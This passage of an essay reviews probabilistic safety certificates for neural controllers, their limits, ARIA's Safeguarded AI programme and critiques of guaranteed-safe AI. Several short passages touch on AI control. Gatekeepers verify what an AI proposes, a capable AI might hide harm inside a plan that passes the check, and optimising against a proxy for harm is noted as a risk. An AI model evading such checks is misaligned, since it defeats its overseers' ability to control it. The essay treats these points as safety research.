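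The idea comes from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which concludes in a footnote that a controller that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least $(1-\eta)^n$. The subtraction above extends this to a certificate that allows some failures. The subtraction is cautious because it assumes nothing about how model failures and unlucky disturbances coincide. If they are independent, one can multiply the two probabilities instead, which gives 81% at 1,000 steps and 33% at 10,000.

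A single reach-avoid task loses much less of its guarantee because it ends. In the model, a run lasts at most $1/\varepsilon$ steps on average, so the probability that the model fails during the run is at most $\eta/\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ this is 0.2%, and a 90% guarantee becomes 89.8%. But if the verifier could establish only $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, the bound on that probability would be 100%, which leaves no guarantee.

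Wu and colleagues argue that finite-time guarantees are more relevant in practice because most real systems operate for a limited time. But for a robot that makes one delivery after another, that limit may be tens of thousands of steps away.

### What other methods need and what they guarantee

Constrained reinforcement learning tracks a cost alongside the reward, for example 1 for a crash, and tries to maximise reward while keeping the expected cost within a limit. It needs no equations, only a system or simulator to run. But the limit applies to an average, so a limit of 0.01 allows a controller that crashes every time from 1% of its starting states. Training aims for this limit but does not prove that the controller meets it. *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger, 2024) points out that these algorithms perform well but include no way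 to check that the learned controller is correct.

Shielding adds a monitor that switches from the main controller to a backup when the system gets too close to an unsafe region, and the backup keeps the system safe. The main controller can then be a network of any size, because the guarantee depends only on the shield. But Delgrange notes that building the shield takes an accurate model of the parts of the environment that matter for safety. For non-linear systems with random disturbances, the shields that Žikelić and colleagues reviewed offer only a statistical guarantee at each step. The errors in that guarantee add up over a run, much like the model failures above.

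Safe exploration deals with the training period, when the controller must try actions whose effects nobody knows yet. The usual approach is to learn the dynamics from data, estimate how wrong the learned model could be, and allow only actions that keep the system in a region that is safe with high probability. This removes the need for an exact $f$, but the guarantee is only as good as the error estimates. Delgrange describes a related method, safe policy improvement, which considers every model consistent with the data and changes the controller only if the change improves it in all of them. The method needs a lot of data and does not scale to general state spaces.

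Statistical testing is the simplest alternative, and it is competitive at modest probabilities. If a controller succeeds in all of 29 independent test runs, one can be 95% confident that its success rate is at least 90%, since a worse controller would pass with probability below $0.9^{29}$, or about 4.7%. The ISTA group certified rates close to 90% on its benchmark tasks. Supporting a rate of 99.99% with the same confidence takes about 30,000 flawless runs. The number of runs required does not depend on the dimension of the state, and the tester needs no model.

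Testing measures an average over the starting states in the test, while a RASM covers each starting state separately. Relying on test results also means assuming that future conditions will resemble the test. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that has driven a million miles safely. That record may stop being a good guide to the car's safety if human drivers become more aggressive around such cars.

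Žikelić and colleagues also object that statistical methods usually do not apply to reach-avoid properties without a time limit, because no finite run can show that a system will never reach its target. This seems too strong, since a tester can set a deadline and count every unfinished run as a failure, which can only underestimate the success rate. The objection does hold for staying safe forever, which no finite run can confirm.

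Testing and certificates can also be combined. *Data-Driven Certificate Synthesis* (2025) describes a way to train a neural certificate on recorded runs and bound the probability that the certificate will fail on a new run.

| Method | What it needs | What it offers | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| RASM | Exact dynamics and disturbance distribution | Proof of success with probability at least $p$ from every starting state | No time limit |
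| Constrained reinforcement learning | A system or simulator, and a cost signal | An attempt to keep expected cost below a limit, without proof | One training episode |
| Shielding | A model of the parts relevant to safety, and a safe backup | Replacement of unsafe actions | As long as the model holds; short runs if the guarantee is statistical |
| Safe exploration | Data, and valid error bounds on the learned dynamics | High probability of staying in a safe region | During training |
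| Statistical testing | Independent runs under realistic conditions | A bound on the average failure rate, at a chosen confidence | The length of a test run |

### Certificates for partly unknown systems

Engineers often know the form of the equations but not every number in them, such as the rate at which a network loses messages. *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (Mallik and Žikelić, 2026) treats each unknown number as an extra state variable that never changes, so one certificate for the enlarged system covers a range of values.

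In their running example, a point on a line moves by $a + u_1 + u_2 w$ at each step. Here $a$ is an action between 0 and 0.6, $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the unknown parameters, and $w$ is random noise between −0.75 and 0.25. Their tool proves that, for $u_1$ between 0.25 and 0.5 and $u_2 = 1$, the point reaches a distant target with probability at least 90% if the controller always chooses 0.6. This is an easy case, because the point moves at least 0.1 towards the target at every step, whatever the noise.

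The user still has to know the range of each parameter, and the parameters have to stay constant, so the method does not cover a motor that gradually wears out. The controller may also take the parameters' values as inputs, in which case somebody has to measure them before using the controller. The automated algorithms work with polynomials, not neural networks. Using the ISTA grid instead would add a dimension for each unknown parameter.

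### Monitoring a certificate during use

Another option is to watch the running system for signs that its certificate is no longer valid. Random disturbances make this harder, because $V$ can rise on any single step by chance. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) solves this with a betting game. The monitor starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets at each step that $V$ will fall by less than the certificate requires.

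One of their examples is a robot that moves 0.01 towards its target with probability 3/4 and slips back 0.01 with probability 1/4. A slip scores 3/4 and a forward step scores −1/4, so the average score is zero if the model is right. If the monitor always stakes half of its money, a slip multiplies the money by 1.375 and a forward step multiplies it by 0.875. Under the model, the expected amount of money therefore stays the same. If the robot reaches a slope where it slips half the time, the money typically grows twentyfold within about 32 steps.

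The monitor raises an alarm when the money reaches 20 units. As long as the certificate is valid, the money is a non-negative supermartingale that starts at 1. The same inequality that bounds the failures of a RASM therefore limits the probability of a false alarm to 5%, however long the monitor runs.

There is no such limit on missed violations. Giacobbe and colleagues weakened the output of a standard linear controller by 5%, which broke the certificate's condition at every step, yet each of their three monitors raised an alarm in at most 19 of 50 runs. When they weakened it by 20%, all three monitors detected the problem in every run, but their median delays ranged from 1,349 to 2,264 observations, far too long for a reach-avoid task that takes 20 steps.

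The monitor does not need the real dynamics, but it must observe the full state at regular intervals. It also cannot correct the system after an alarm. Giacobbe and colleagues leave backup controllers and repair to future work.

Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, use monitoring to avoid verifying the whole state space in advance. While the system runs, their monitor checks a barrier function over a region around the system's possible next states. The assurance extends only as far as this lookahead.

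### Repairing a controller without a model

Yu and colleagues use a monitor to find training data. They assume that the dynamics are deterministic but otherwise unknown, and that they can run the system and observe it. The controller is paired with a barrier function, which should be non-negative at starting states and negative at unsafe ones, and should not fall too quickly along a run. The monitor flags observed states that are unsafe or that violate one of these conditions. The learner then retrains the controller and barrier networks on the flagged states.

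They tested this on a simulated delivery drone with eight state variables, flying among 1,024 other drones. The original controller kept the drone out of the unsafe region 93.99% of the time. Retraining on unsafe states alone raised this to 96.61%. When the monitor also flagged violations of the barrier function's conditions, the rate rose to 99.13%, even though the monitor flagged fewer states (548 instead of 878). An unproven certificate can evidently still show where a controller needs more training.

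These percentages are shares of time in test runs, not proven probabilities. After the repair that reached 99.13%, the barrier function met the condition on how quickly it may fall only 90.66% of the time, up from 45.38%, so it does not prove that the drone is safe. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a repaired controller has no guarantee and could in principle be worse than the original, although they never saw this happen. They recommend the method for controllers that are already safe at least 90% of the time.

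## How the work fits proposals for guaranteed safe AI

In 2024 Dalrymple and colleagues gave the name "guaranteed safe AI" to several research agendas for giving AI systems quantitative safety guarantees. The co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Alessandro Abate, who also works on supermartingale certificates. They argue that tests alone cannot show that a dangerous system is safe. Testers examined ChatGPT for months, and users still found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. They would like AI to follow the example of civil engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, but a better theory of structures brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

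### World model, specification and verifier

The framework divides a guarantee into a world model (a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings), a specification and a verifier. In the ISTA method, the world model consists of the dynamics $f$ and the distribution $d$, the specification is the reach-avoid property with the probability $p$, and the verifier is the program that checks $V$ on a grid.

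Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

- World models run from 0 to 5. Level 1 is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, Level 3 is a probabilistic model that human experts have fully audited, and Level 4 is a model with a formal proof that it soundly simplifies the laws of physics. Level 5 needs no model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world.
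- Specifications run from 0 to 7. Level 3 is a hand-written specification of a limited property, and Level 7 encodes everything people might want in any situation.
- Verifiers run from 0 to 10. The low levels are tests of increasing thoroughness. Level 9 is a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, and Level 10 adds a proof short enough for people to read and check.

The table shows where the ISTA method would fall. These ratings are inferred from the definitions and do not come from Dalrymple and colleagues.

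| Part | ISTA method | Likely level | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Hand-written equations and a noise distribution | 3 of 5, if experts have audited them | The user |
| Specification | A target, an unsafe region and a probability | 3 of 7 | The user |
| Verifier | A proven bound on the probability of failure | 9 of 10 | The method |

The rating for the world model is the least certain. Dalrymple and colleagues write that manual modelling would produce a model at Level 4 or 5, but this does not fit their own definitions. Level 4 requires a formal proof that the model follows from physics, which writing down a pendulum's equations does not provide, and Level 5 uses no world model.

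The method is therefore strong as a verifier, but the user has to provide the world model and the specification. The framework also requires a richer world model than a RASM can use. The model should cover every effect that matters to the specification and allow for uncertainty that nobody can assign probabilities to. A RASM assumes one fixed distribution of disturbances, although the later work on unknown parameters partly relaxes this assumption.

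The two approaches also differ in what they verify and when. The ISTA group verifies a controller once, before anyone uses it. Guaranteed safe AI includes this, but many of its designs use the verifier as a gatekeeper during operation. An AI system that nobody understands proposes an action or a plan, and the gatekeeper lets it through only with a proof that it meets the specification. The same world model and specification can then be reused for the next AI system, which spreads the work of building them. A RASM is harder to reuse because it applies to one controller, and if someone retrains that controller, the verifier has to check it again.

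### Replacing the network with a program

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) made a more radical proposal in *Provably safe systems*. Powerful AI would run only as proof-carrying code, software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets its specification. Special hardware would block any other code. DNA synthesisers, drones and data centres would likewise require a proof before acting.

Most of this software would consist of ordinary programs rather than neural networks. Tegmark and Omohundro consider the inner workings of language models "far too messy" for easy verification. They see neural networks as good at learning but unnecessary once somebody has extracted what the network learned and rewritten it as an ordinary program. Either an AI system would write that program directly, or researchers would recover it from the network's weights through mechanistic interpretability, the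 study of how networks compute their outputs. People would still decide on the specification, with help from AI.

The ISTA group instead keeps the neural network in use. This works because its networks are small, with about 17,000 weights each in the two-dimensional tasks.

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that AI safety requires proof. They base this on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof. A computer has finitely many states, so if no proof of its safety exists, there must be some way to make it unsafe, and a sufficiently powerful AI might find it. This argument holds for a completely described machine. But a proof can be too long for anyone to find, so failing to find one does not show that the machine has a flaw.

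The argument also assumes an intelligent adversary, but a RASM's guarantee covers only random disturbances. In the walk on twelve positions, an opponent who chose each step could move the token from position 1 to the unsafe position 10 in nine steps. For the guarantee to hold against such an opponent, $V$ would have to decrease for every possible disturbance, not just on average.

Tegmark has since worked on the software half of the plan, under the name "vericoding". A neural network writes a program and a proof that the program is correct, and only the program goes into use. *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) reported success rates of 27% in Lean, 44% in Rust and 82% in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier.

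### A British programme that cites the method

The ISTA papers have a documented link to this movement. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body, has put £59 million into a programme called Safeguarded AI. Dalrymple designed and first directed it, and Nora Ammann, another co-author of the 2024 framework, now runs it. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's May 2026 thesis for the programme, gives reach-avoid supermartingales as an example of the certificates that the programme's tools should be able to express, and lists the ISTA paper on chaining controllers among its 17 items of further reading.

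Ammann wants neural certificates because an AI can do the hard work of finding one, while a small, trusted program can check it with far less computation. Her example is a neural network that keeps a power grid stable. The ISTA verifier cannot yet handle that example, because a power grid has far too many state variables for its check.

The programme, which began in 2024, originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and so to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers. ARIA planned to give £18 million to a non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning for this, but cancelled that part in November 2025. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that leading AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably acquire the necessary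 skills anyway. ARIA moved the money to the programme's mathematical tools.

ARIA then dropped a planned funding round for cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment, but let existing projects finish. On its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA explains that the programme had wanted to demonstrate a safer way of deploying AI than a general-purpose chat service. This assumed that developers might not make high-risk models openly available, which ARIA now considers false. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

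The programme now focuses on cybersecurity first. As a demonstration, Dalrymple suggested a formally verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page invites teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, in eight-week cycles, while a separate team attacks the results. Ammann still hopes to extend the work to cyber-physical systems as the tools mature, but the programme ends in late 2027.

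ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyberattacks, not to difficulty modelling physical systems. Because of the change, the programme's first demonstrations will provide little evidence about controllers like those the ISTA group certifies.

### From a pendulum to a general-purpose agent

A RASM for a language-model agent that reads instructions, writes text and operates a computer would need a state that includes at least the text the agent is working with. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments, there are $10^{5000}$ possible texts of 1,000 fragments. The grid method needs only finitely many checks because nearby states behave similarly, but texts do not have this property. For example, deleting the word "not" from an instruction barely changes the text but reverses what the agent should do.

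Defining the unsafe region $U$ is another obstacle. For a pendulum, it is a range of angles and speeds. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, and see no easy way to express that requirement as a formula. Whether advice is harmful depends on facts about the world and on what the listener does with it, and people disagree about borderline cases. One could forbid only advice that the chatbot believes is harmful, but that would require a reliable way to read its beliefs. A measurable substitute for harm may work until a capable system starts optimising against it.

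The dynamics $f$ would have to include people. Dalrymple and colleagues note that an accurate and easily understood model of human behaviour would amount to artificial general intelligence.

The size of the network is another problem. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a small language model, with a few billion weights, is far too large for verification tools to handle usefully. Such a model is more than a hundred thousand times the size of an ISTA controller. Ammann largely agrees, but replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that in this framework the gatekeeper verifies what the network proposes, so nobody has to verify the network itself. This removes the problem of the weights, but the problems of the state space, the definition of harm and the people remain.

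### The dispute over world models

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) gives the most detailed criticism. Its central example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had formally verified that bugs would not make the lander's software fail, but had proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

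Dickson also says that advocates want to prove failure rates of 0%. This is unfair to Dalrymple and colleagues, whose framework allows a bound on the probability of failure, such as the one a RASM provides. The objection about physical models does not depend on this point, because a 90% guarantee needs a correct model just as a 100% guarantee does.

Ammann's main reply is that a model can be correct without being precise. For instance, it can give only an upper bound of 50 degrees for a temperature, and the guarantee then has to hold for every value the model allows. Ammann calls such a model a sound overapproximation.

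A model that allows for more possibilities supports weaker guarantees. If we know only that the token steps up with probability at most 0.6, instead of exactly 0.4, the best possible guarantee of safely reaching the target drops from about 99% to about 66%. If we know nothing about that probability, there is no guarantee. The modeller has to choose a range wide enough to include the true probability but narrow enough to prove something useful, and the proof does not show whether the range was wide enough.

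Dalrymple and colleagues propose to treat people in the same way. The model lists a set of possible behaviours rather than predicting what a person will do, and the verifier checks the specification against all of them. For a car, the set might include a pedestrian stepping into the road at any moment. But then no car moving at normal speed past a pavement could be proved safe, since it could not always stop in time. Excluding that behaviour would make a proof possible, but the proof would depend on an assumption that a real pedestrian can break.

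Dickson doubts that anyone can prove a DNA sequence harmless, because this would require simulating its effects on a human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, whereas a body has about 36 trillion cells. Ammann answers that a virus has to enter a cell before it can infect anyone, so it is enough to model whether any of its proteins could get it through the cell's membrane. This check is much easier, and it errs on the safe side by rejecting some useful gene therapies. But it covers only one kind of harm. Dickson had already mentioned another, inserting a sequence directly into human DNA with the gene-editing tool CRISPR.

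In a comment on Ammann's essay, Omohundro narrows the task further. A biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the synthesiser cannot make anything else. This seems much more feasible, mainly because it leaves the biology to the board. It also resembles the ISTA method, in which a person decides which states are unsafe and the proof takes that decision as given.

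In a more general reply to doubts about world models, Dalrymple and colleagues argue that an AI system that could seriously endanger humanity would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, so the world must be predictable enough for accurate models to exist. This does not quite follow, because an AI carrying out a plan needs to predict what happens along one route and can correct its mistakes on the way, while a safety proof has to cover every route the AI might take. The AI's predictions may also be spread through its weights in a form that no verifier can use.

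They argue more convincingly that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Hatfield-Dodds agrees that examining assumptions is valuable but would rather do it directly, by listing possible threats and asking why each would or would not be a problem.

### Narrow tasks for a gatekeeper

Ammann considers the approach unpromising for chatbots and best suited to fields with solid science and little chaos, such as electrical grids and supply chains. For tasks in these fields, she suggests specifying which states the system must not enter, adding a performance goal, and treating the result as a "reach-avoid problem", which is the kind of problem that RASMs solve.

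She also describes a way to reduce what the gatekeeper has to prove. An advanced controller runs the system, with a simple controller as backup. At each step, the gatekeeper checks only that the backup could still bring the system to safety if it took over within the next two steps. Like the shields used in reinforcement learning, this approach needs a backup that works and a model that is accurate near the boundary.

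A capable AI might also hide something harmful in a plan that passes the check. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the plan is the only correct solution. The AI could then choose only whether to answer, which conveys at most one bit. But control problems rarely have a single solution. Many settings of a controller's weights can satisfy the same reach-avoid property, so uniqueness would require a much tighter specification. Ammann suggests limiting the AI's range of choices where uniqueness is impractical.

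In a comment on the essay, Hatfield-Dodds objected that advocates point to closed, well-understood domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but to the dangers of general AI to argue that it is important. Ammann's best answer is that narrow applications can reduce those dangers indirectly. A verified power grid would be harder for a hostile AI or its users to attack, even if nothing were guaranteed about the AI itself. That is a good reason to build verified infrastructure, but verifying infrastructure gives no assurance about what a general-purpose agent will do elsewhere.

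### Cheaper proofs about software

The proponents expected AI to learn to find proofs, and it has. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* presented the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, which the AI model Claude wrote largely autonomously in 11 days. The proof contains 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

In October, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), by researchers from Anthropic and the company Theorem, described how Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Such proofs used to take experts years. AI suits this work because a wrong proof does little damage. As Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) points out, the proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the AI has to try again. The ISTA learner and verifier divide the work in the same way.

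The proofs cover only 239 entry points, which are small programs that feed test inputs to the libraries, and show only that these programs finish without crashing or misusing memory. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the guarantees apply to inputs under 64 megabytes in a modelled environment with a RISC-V processor and Linux.

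So even these proofs need a world model, though an unusually good one is available. Engineers designed the processor to follow written rules, and they can use those rules as the model. Hardware can still depart from the rules, and Dalrymple and colleagues mention attackers who broke into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the chips. For a road, a crowd or a human cell, there are no design rules, so people have to infer the model from observations.

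AI can help with this as well, by proposing equations, searching the scientific literature or finding cases that a modeller overlooked. Ammann expects a great deal from such assistants, though she wants human experts to audit the models they produce. Dickson expects AI to help much more with proofs than with models. One reason to think so is that a modelling assistant has no equivalent of the proof checker. A checker can reject an invalid proof, but it will accept a valid one even if the proof relies on a model that doesn't match any real motor.

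Better proof search could reduce the computation needed for verification in the ISTA method. An AI might find a certificate simple enough to verify with algebra instead of a grid, which would make verification practical for systems with more state variables. Someone would still have to run a particular motor and measure its behavior to find out whether $f$ and $d$ describe it.
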